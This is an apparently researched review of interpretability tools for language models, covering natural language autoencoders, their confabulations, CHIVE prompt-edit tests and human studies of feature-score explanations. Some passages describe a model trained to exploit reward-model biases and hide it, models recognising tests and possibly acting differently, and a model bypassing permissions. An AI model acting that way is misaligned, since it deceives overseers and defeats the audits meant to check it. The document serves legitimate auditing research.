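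During reinforcement learning, a penalty helps keep the verbaliser's word probabilities close to what they were after supervised training. Without such measures, the two copies could develop a private code that earned high rewards but meant nothing to people. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To look for a subtler code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

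The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The supervised start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A value of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the statements in a description are true, since the formula compares only activations.

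### What the descriptions have helped to find

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. An oracle would have been less useful because nobody had a reason to ask it about the user's native language.

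They also gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had calculated 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. A separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this account.

A more demanding test was an auditing game. The researchers took a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. The biases came from an invented Oxford study. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent then had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that the agent succeeded 12 to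 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. It also benefited from earlier work showing which layer contained information about the biases, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model might not have that help. NLAs trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the motive. When agents could search the model's pretraining data, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and an NLA gave no extra benefit.

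Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether the descriptions depend on what is in the activation. They added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in king − man + woman, and gave the result to the verbaliser. At the most informative token, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the expected word (here "queen"), and the subtracted word almost never appeared. Association alone doesn't explain this, because in cases where the description of "woman" alone never mentioned the target, descriptions of the combined activation still mentioned it 77 to 82 per cent of the time. So a verbaliser can recover the meaning of an activation that no text produced, at least when the meaning is a single word.

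### More informative and less accurate

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report less favourable evidence in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model answered questions about a source text using only the NLA's description, and another compared each statement in the description with the text.

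| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen from ten | Statements unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions contain a lot of correct information, but more than three quarters of their statements are not supported by the text. One source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that a real name is coming, but the names it contains are "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

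Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs to see how these properties develop. To measure usefulness, they compared descriptions of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the supervised start, the right description made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. A few hundred updates later, the ratio had risen to between three and eleven. But the proportion of unsupported statements and the number of writing faults also increased, and an index combining them had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with reconstruction quality. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count the claims. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate in either study.

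This can happen because an invented name may still help the reconstructor, and so earn reward, if it points to roughly the right kind of activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims damaged reconstruction most, but removing false claims on a related subject did more damage than removing unrelated ones.

The figures in the table come from comparing descriptions with the source text, so they are not error rates for claims about the model. A model can represent something that the text doesn't support. For example, when Opus 4.6 treated an English speaker as Russian, a description that mentioned Russian was unsupported by the prompt but correct about the model. Nobody knows how often claims about a model's internal reasoning are false, because there is usually nothing to check them against.

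### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues identify another weakness in the reward, which is that it can ignore useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the two that remain average to zero. The reconstructor's best single guess is therefore no better than before, and the verbaliser gets no extra reward. With activations of length 1, the smallest expected error is

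2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations compatible with the description. Here μ is zero with or without the description, so the error is 2 in both cases.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between east and north, "east or west" is now useful because it rules out north. The verbaliser can therefore earn a reward for narrowing the possibilities even when their average stays the same. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, while unsupported claims grew more slowly and the text had fewer writing faults. But the reward still depends on how well the text predicts an activation, and Lek and colleagues accept that it may reward unsupported wording.

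In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) follow normal training with a short phase that rewards descriptions for true claims about the text and penalises them for false ones, as judged by a language model. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate without much loss elsewhere, except that they became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. When the reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Lek and colleagues point out that judging descriptions by the text alone could also discourage a verbaliser from reporting information that is present only in the activation, such as a model's mistaken belief about its user.

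Bazzani and Mossing's other changes give the verbaliser more information. It receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. The extra layers matter because a model may represent a fact clearly in an early layer and less clearly later. In a separate version, the verbaliser can also describe the average activation over as many as 256 tokens, so long transcripts take less computation to cover. Averaging helped reveal that a model had fabricated information, since the signs extended over a whole passage, but it hid a secret word that was detectable mainly at the start of the answer.

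Bazzani and Mossing also show that descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's direct answers. They gave Qwen3-8B essays written in English and asked which of nine languages was the writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the essays alone, so the same test would reveal less about a stronger model.

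Every test score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. With further training, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less likely to reveal the historical period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer. Scores on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer also stopped improving early. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

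### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better reconstruction could never show that a description is a true explanation. In their example, a state is described as being active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words identifies the state, and the rest of the description is a claim about its role.

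If the list is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, deleting the claim about softening bad news doesn't change the score. A false claim in its place, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would score just as well unless the new words led the reconstructor to a different activation. By contrast, suppressing the state and checking whether the model still softens bad news would test the claim about the state's role.

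This argument resembles the earlier objection to text written from feature scores, that a perfect match with the table doesn't show that the table is right. The problem is worse with an NLA, because the reward doesn't require individual statements to match anything. The deletion experiment doesn't solve it, because it covered only claims about the input text and its results are consistent with the reward depending on how close a claim brings the reconstructor to the activation.

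Supporters can reply that some descriptions have passed an intervention test. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its internal state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

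The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers would be penalized, and the resulting change to the activation made odd answers more common. The edit didn't include an instruction to write any particular number. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

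Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection between the state and the output. They deny that this makes the state a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers would respond to the same change. They also argue, correctly, that the evidence comes from the intervention rather than the reconstruction score. NLAs are still useful, because the edited description provided both a hypothesis and a way to test it, with much less work than tracing features by hand.

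The other reply is that Anthropic's researchers read for themes rather than relying on single statements, and give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. In their tests on ordinary text, broad claims about the subject were more often true than specific details, and recurring claims were more often true than isolated ones. But these tests, too, checked only claims about the input, and a verbaliser could repeat the same mistaken account of a model's purpose at every token. Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are least available for hidden goals and deception, where auditors need them most.

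Descriptions of a model's internal state have been used to measure evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. They suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations in Anthropic's sample. The measure generally fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they altered the model's internal representation of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern without any belief about being tested. The distinction between these states may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust a safety test, because either could lead the model to behave differently in the test. But it matters a great deal if the description also gives a motive,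 such as wanting to deceive the testers.

Šekrst and Geld therefore propose separating claims that identify a state from claims about its role. An auditor could edit a claim about the role and see whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor can use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activation and test whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies. They would require this test before a claim goes into an audit report, but not when researchers are only looking for ideas.

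### Use in monitoring

The compute NLAs require limits how widely they can be used. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers, requires less compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that needs only one linear calculation per layer, although it produces individual words rather than sentences.

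Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to uses like these. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved from seeking a complete account of how networks work towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

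## Which kind of explanation best predicts what a model will do?

Hong and Roth compared feature scores with natural-language explanations by testing simulatability, or how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's outputs. They asked a language model a question about a Wikipedia passage, collected several explanations of its answer, and measured how much each one helped a predictor guess the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

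The explained models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the questions were 1,204 pairs from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. GPT-5-mini predicted the models' answers, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the explained model's answer exactly.

### Six explanations of one answer

Hong and Roth got the feature scores from a SHAP-based version of MExGen, the method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024). MExGen alters parts of an input text and scores each part by how much the output changes. Their version scored each sentence of the passage by its effect on the probability of the model's answer, then scored the words in the highest-scoring sentence.

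In one example, the question is who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the answer is Arthur Woolf. According to the top sentence, Woolf invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented the engine in 1805. The top token is "Arthur". A fixed template presents the sentence, the token or both. GPT-4o-mini's fluent rewrite mentions the patent but leaves out the method.

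The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the predictor's accuracy. The last column repeats the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 | +3.9 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Top sentence and token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 | +3.9 |
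| Fluent rewrite of the scores | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| Model's explanation after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 | +1.6 |
| Model's chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 | +17.9 |

### Unit size, wording and source

Sentences helped the predictor far more than tokens did, and using more tokens didn't close the gap. Averaged over the three models, three tokens added 0.6 points and three sentences added 16.9. In both examples that Hong and Roth print in full, the top token is part of the model's answer, so the predictor had already seen it.

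A sentence also gives the predictor part of the passage. Hong and Roth's formal description includes the passage in the predictor's input, but the prompts they print leave it out. The Woolf sentence therefore supplies new facts, such as the year 1804, and one of them may be the answer to the follow-up question. Randomly chosen sentences added only 4.5 points for Llama, so the choice of sentence matters. But a simple search for the words of the answer would often find the same sentence, and Hong and Roth did not test that method.

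The effect of wording is clearest when the rewrite is compared with the template that includes both sentence and token, because both start from the same material. For Llama, the rewrite added 1.7 points and the template added 8.9. The rewrite probably added less because it lost content. The rewriter had to justify one answer in one concise sentence, so it left out details that could have helped answer a different question. Strict matching doesn't explain the difference, since the rewrite's gain was only 1.9 on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

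But some of the differences come from the predictor. With GPT-5-mini, adding the token to the full top sentence roughly halved the gain. With DeepSeek-R1, adding the token made no difference, and the top sentence alone helped much less than it did with GPT-5-mini.

Two explanations from the same model can also differ widely in how much they help predict its answers. Llama's chain of thought added 24.0 points, while the explanation it gave after answering added 3.2, although their average lengths were similar (31 and 26 words). The gain from the top sentence fell between the two, so the results don't show that either scores or self-explanations are better in general.

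One of the printed examples raises a doubt about the chain-of-thought figure. The follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought, which should explain the answer to the original question, states that the passage doesn't mention that office. The original question may have been about the same office. But if the chain of thought came from the follow-up question, it revealed the answer to that question.

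The advantage of chain of thought also depends on the task. In their earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth used yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge and come without a passage. Chain of thought added 30 points with a weaker predictor and 15 with a stronger one. Explanations written after the answer added slightly more, 32 and 16 points.

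### Borrowed reasoning

A chain of thought can help a predictor because it reveals something about the model or because it contains information about the passage. To separate these effects, Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's chain of thought improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

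That comparison changes the model being predicted as well as the match between model and reasoning, and Mistral's answers were harder to predict whichever reasoning the predictor had. It is fairer to hold the predicted model fixed:

| Model being predicted | With its own reasoning | With another model's reasoning (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +20.9 |
| Mistral | +18.4 | +16.9 |
| Qwen | +22.3 | +21.0 |

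Another model's reasoning therefore gives 87 to 94 per cent of the gain. Most of the gain comes from information about the question, and only a few points come from information specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than another model's did.

Hong and Roth also trained a small student model to imitate each of the three models, with or without adding their explanations to the training data. The student could read the passage when it answered new questions. Training on chains of thought improved its imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3, while training on top sentences changed the results by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. The two set-ups aren't equivalent, because the student didn't see an explanation during the test, but the result fits the suspicion that the sentences had mainly been supplying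 missing text.

### Scores against true and false explanations

The reasons for a real model's answers aren't known, so Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained models to follow known rules. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed its own hidden decision tree, which used one to four of the ten input fields. A third of the copies also learned to state their true rule, another third learned to state a false rule based on other fields, and the rest gave only the decision.

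An agent saw ten decisions by one copy, sometimes with extra evidence, and had to predict the copy's other decisions. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from the evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about 2 points.

| Extra evidence | Model states its true rule | Model gives no reasons | Model states a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
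| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradient-based scores for each field | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Labelled sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

The model's true explanations were the best evidence of what it would do, but its false ones were worse than having no explanation. Feature scores were nearly as good as true explanations, and they hardly changed when the model gave false reasons. An auditor who can't tell whether a model's explanations are true would be safer using the scores.

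But the scores added only 3 to 6 points. They identified the relevant fields well but didn't show a tree's thresholds or how it combined the fields. When a tree used four fields, every method was right only 57 to 61 per cent of the time.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the best gradient-based scores, but about 2 per cent or less of the variation in readings from the sparse autoencoder and other activation-based tools. Those readings mostly reflected which fields were in the input, and the agent could already see that.

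Neither study compares a table of scores with a narrative. Hong and Roth's rewrites were single sentences, and the models being explained were far smaller than today's frontier models. Language models made all the predictions. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, people and a language model answered the same yes-or-no prediction questions and agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, so an explanation that suits one kind of reader may not suit the other.

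### Claims from prompt edits

Planted rules and pairs of exam questions are a long way from the odd things models do in ordinary use. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated way to find such behaviour and test what causes it. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
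2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The explanation of Gemma-3-27B's mistake about the function `randomNum(max, min)` came from this process. Renaming the parameters almost eliminated the error, so the claim that renaming them changes the behaviour is true. Removing the rest of the code only changed the error rate from 87 to 93 per cent, so the claim that removing the surrounding code changes the behaviour is false. The error rate was still 73 per cent when a comment in the code explained what the two parameters do.

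Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims. The false ones are hard to dismiss at a glance, because the investigator thought them plausible enough to test. An investigation costs about two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A predictor read the transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. When given one of these tools, it could also request up to five readings of the model's activations. It could not run the edit, since that would reveal the answer. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

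| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. It also held when the number of requests varied and when another model spent a night improving the prompts. Nobody knows how high a perfect reader of activations could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

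### Two topics and no link

The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the NLA's text for 3 (0.6 per cent). Weaker clues to the link appeared for 47 per cent of these claims, but also for 30 per cent of claims where the edit had no effect. Adding the clues to the transcript-based prediction improved its score by only 0.001.

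In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", a well-known streamer whose name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. Changing that default stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc". The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with a celebrity's name on its own and that the default didn't matter. Without the NLA, the predictor had slightly favoured the correct answer.

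Other descriptions helped. Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text, for building a chatbot. Nothing in the NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma represented this limitation, and the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would have no effect. Overall, the NLA made the predictor more inclined to expect no effect. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent when the edit had no effect and fell from 73 to 63 per cent when it had one.

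A visible chain of thought can also miss the cause of a model's choice. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, reasoning that it was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 answers.

### Why the same tools work in auditing games

These tools had helped auditors find secrets that researchers had trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the cause lies. Narrow training leaves traces that are unrelated to the prompt. If a model is hiding a word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is part of the prompt, so a description that mentions it adds little.

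Zhong and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their models had also learned hidden rules from narrow training, and every relevant field was again in the prompt, yet activation-based tools didn't help. A tool's usefulness seems to depend on whether it has to reveal a concept missing from the prompt or show which visible concept affected the output. Gradient-based scores address the second task more directly, but CHIVE has not tested them.

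In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, one of the researchers calls the test fair and the result a reason to think less of the tools. The researcher adds that the strongest case for the tools is their use on questions that prompt edits can't settle, such as whether a model refrained from serious harm only because it recognised a test. Answering that with edits would require a scenario that gives the model a chance to kill someone and still looks real.

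This is a reasonable defence of using the tools, but it isn't evidence that they work in those cases. In their own announcement, Karvonen and colleagues point out that statements about a model's beliefs often imply a counterfactual. Learning that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass its permissions is reassuring only if it would not have bypassed them had it thought otherwise. They conclude that causal claims from these tools are only "suggestive evidence".

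Another defence is that the tools suggest hypotheses for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours from the original NLA paper, including the Russian replies to English prompts, and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. A tool may also be more useful for noticing a problem in thousands of transcripts than for explaining one that somebody has already described.

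### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts, asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and trained them on the measured answers. The larger model also acted as its own investigator, so it wasn't just learning from a stronger model.

On new claims, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got from reading the same transcripts. They also got better at identifying when a hint had decided their answer, although the training had not targeted hints. When a user stated an opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute, the untrained Qwen3-8B predicted in every case that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted this for 82 per cent of the answers that depended on the opinion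 and 9 per cent of those that didn't. The larger model improved less, from identifying none of the answers that depended on the opinion to identifying 11 per cent, with no false alarms. Even so, the training transferred more broadly than Hase and Potts's training on hints alone.

The ability to predict a model's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports the opposite result, that outside models did much worse when trained on the same data. Its tests mostly checked whether a model had misbehaved and differed in kind from the training data, so the outside models may have been worse at generalising. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their own varied data may have been too small for an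 advantage from self-knowledge to appear.

Yes-or-no predictions are of limited use, since anyone with a proposed edit and access to the model can test the edit directly. An open explanation would be more valuable because it could name a cause nobody had thought of. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give open explanations, the larger model's accuracy at attributing answers to hints rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. Both models' explanations of ordinary behaviour misled the strongest predictors.

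## Do people understand and decide better with scores or with text?

Most explanations are for people. Compared with language models, people may find a table of scores harder to read and a story more persuasive. Researchers have asked people whether they like an explanation, tested whether they understand it, and measured whether they make better decisions with it. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

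### What readers like

Martens and colleagues surveyed readers of SHAPstories, the texts that GPT-4 writes from SHAP scores. The 66 members of the public found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2 per cent of their judgments. Among 36 data scientists from the researchers' network, who also saw the scores, the figure was 77.8 per cent. Only 39 per cent of the data scientists felt that the stories made them more confident in their understanding, but 83 per cent said they would probably use them to explain predictions to a general audience.

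The members of the public saw the story and a description of the features but no scores, so they couldn't check whether the story matched the scores. Another of the surveys suggests that readers' approval depends only partly on evidence. In it, 82 people wrote their own explanations of why a classifier had mislabelled some images, then compared them with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own 75.4 per cent of the time when it had information on which part of the image changed the label when blurred, and 66.8 per cent of the time when it didn't.

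Clinicians' opinions are similarly favourable. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that combined SHAP scores with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. They all rated the same reports, so the survey doesn't show what the text added. It also didn't test whether the reports improved their diagnoses.

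In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians mostly liked SHAP plots, and many said the plots matched their clinical experience. This match is evidence that the plots are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model. Several clinicians found the axis labels unclear until they heard a brief explanation, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Even experts in a subject may need some text to interpret the scores.

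### Do stories improve understanding?

Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension. They asked 68 people to imagine that they worked at a bank and to answer four questions about an AI model's credit assessments. Each question appeared twice, once with a SHAP plot and once with a story.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
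| How would changing two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which credit decision would you make? (correct if it matches the model's) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. Readers took about 11 per cent longer with the stories, and their credit decisions didn't match the model's any more often.

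The largest difference is on the question that most favours text. SHAPstories end with a summary, so readers could compare it with the summaries they had to choose from, while people with a plot had to put the bars into words themselves. The applicant also changed each time a question was asked, so an easier applicant could account for part of any difference. Feature scores don't generally show how an output will respond to a change, so some correct answers to the second question may have come from common sense.

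The stories and plots also differed in content, because a story leaves out minor features and may add reasons. So the test is good evidence that lay readers get more from a story than from an unfamiliar plot, but it doesn't show that they need a story, since a plain sentence such as "being unemployed counted most against this applicant" might have worked just as well.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared stories with plain text as ways to explain causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows showing which variables affect which. They gave 240 adults causal graphs, one about private tutoring and test scores and the other about interest rates and inflation. Half the participants also read text that stated the relationships directly, and the other half read a story that added characters, goals and a sequence of events. Both texts drew on the same list of facts, and their lengths differed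 by less than 10 per cent. The study tested explanations of causal graphs rather than model outputs, so it bears on the story format in general.

Participants answered 91.5 per cent of the questions correctly with the story and 87.9 per cent with the direct text. The researchers analysed this difference with two statistical models, which gave different verdicts:

| Statistical model | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant? |
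|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a given person | 1.55 | 0.34 to 7.10 | no |
| Effect on the group average | 1.89 | 1.02 to 3.48 | yes, just |

An odds ratio compares the number of right answers per wrong answer between two groups. The story group gave about 10.8 right answers for each wrong one and the direct-text group about 7.3, so the raw odds ratio is about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

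The first model estimates how much a story would change one person's odds of answering correctly, so it also has to estimate each participant's ability. That was difficult because the questions were so easy that 77 per cent of participants got all six right. Someone with a perfect score might normally get 95 per cent of such questions right, or 99.9 per cent, which correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 999 to 1. This uncertainty about ability makes the estimated effect of the story very uncertain too. The second model compares the average performance of the two groups without estimating anyone's ability, so its interval is much narrower.

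The researchers had made the first model their main test, so the overall result is inconclusive. Any benefit is probably small. When they converted the first model's results into average accuracy, the story's advantage was 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.3.

Stories may help more with some kinds of reasoning. Their clearest advantage was on two questions about whether to hold constant a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. For example, if tutoring affects test scores partly by changing how much students sleep, comparing only students who sleep equally long hides part of tutoring's effect. On these questions, the story group scored an estimated 9 points higher in the second model, but the first model's estimate was again too uncertain to be significant. The story also made readers feel more present in the situation, but did not make them trust the causal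 model more.

Deng and colleagues then let 24 other people choose among a graph, direct text and a story. Everyone relied on the graph, its values or its interactive controls. Twenty used the direct text to check details such as whether an effect was positive or negative. Nearly everyone used the story or saw some value in it, especially for unfamiliar subjects, but seven found the characters or plot distracting. One participant got a first idea from the story and then checked it against the direct text, which an interface with only one format would not allow.

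### What readers learn from scores

People can learn to use feature scores well. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's classifications of wine, incomes or forest cover from five features. Each participant saw either no scores, unsigned scores showing only each feature's importance, or signed scores that also showed the direction of its effect. After ten practice cases, people with signed scores predicted significantly better than people with none, although the exact pattern varied between datasets.

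In an earlier session where 20 students reasoned aloud, everyone given signed scores roughly added up the bars on each side and chose the side with the larger total. Because the scores roughly add up to the output, someone can predict the output this way without understanding how the model uses any feature.

But people did learn something about the model from the scores. Those who had practised with either kind of score still predicted better after the researchers took the scores away than people who had never seen any. However, another 165 people failed a comprehension check and didn't take part, so the results apply only to readers who could already understand the display.

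Unsigned scores led to less consistent reasoning. One student decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "Vinegar Taint" was more important than alcohol, without considering their values. In the main study, the answers in 22 to 35 per cent of sessions with unsigned scores best fitted a strategy that ignored the scores. The sign therefore seems to matter to readers, although many heat maps leave it out.

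Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more correct scores improve understanding. They showed 200 graduates wavy lines classified by a simulated AI. Each line's class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map was meant to highlight that stretch, and between 55 and 100 per cent of the highlighted area was in the right place. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on new lines.

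| Highlighted area in the right place | Average accuracy | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Participants were clearly less accurate when the heat maps were 70 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, but the study was too small to determine whether the drop in accuracy at 85 per cent was real. A small improvement on a test of faithfulness may therefore make no difference to readers. Every participant saw a heat map, so the study couldn't test whether a mostly wrong one is worse than none.

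Even perfect heat maps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 80 per cent of their predictions right, while many others did little better than chance. Only 12 of the 23 could name the rule. The heat map showed where to look but not what to look for. A sentence such as "a peak here means class A" would have added that information, but Baer and colleagues didn't test text, so we don't know whether it would have helped.

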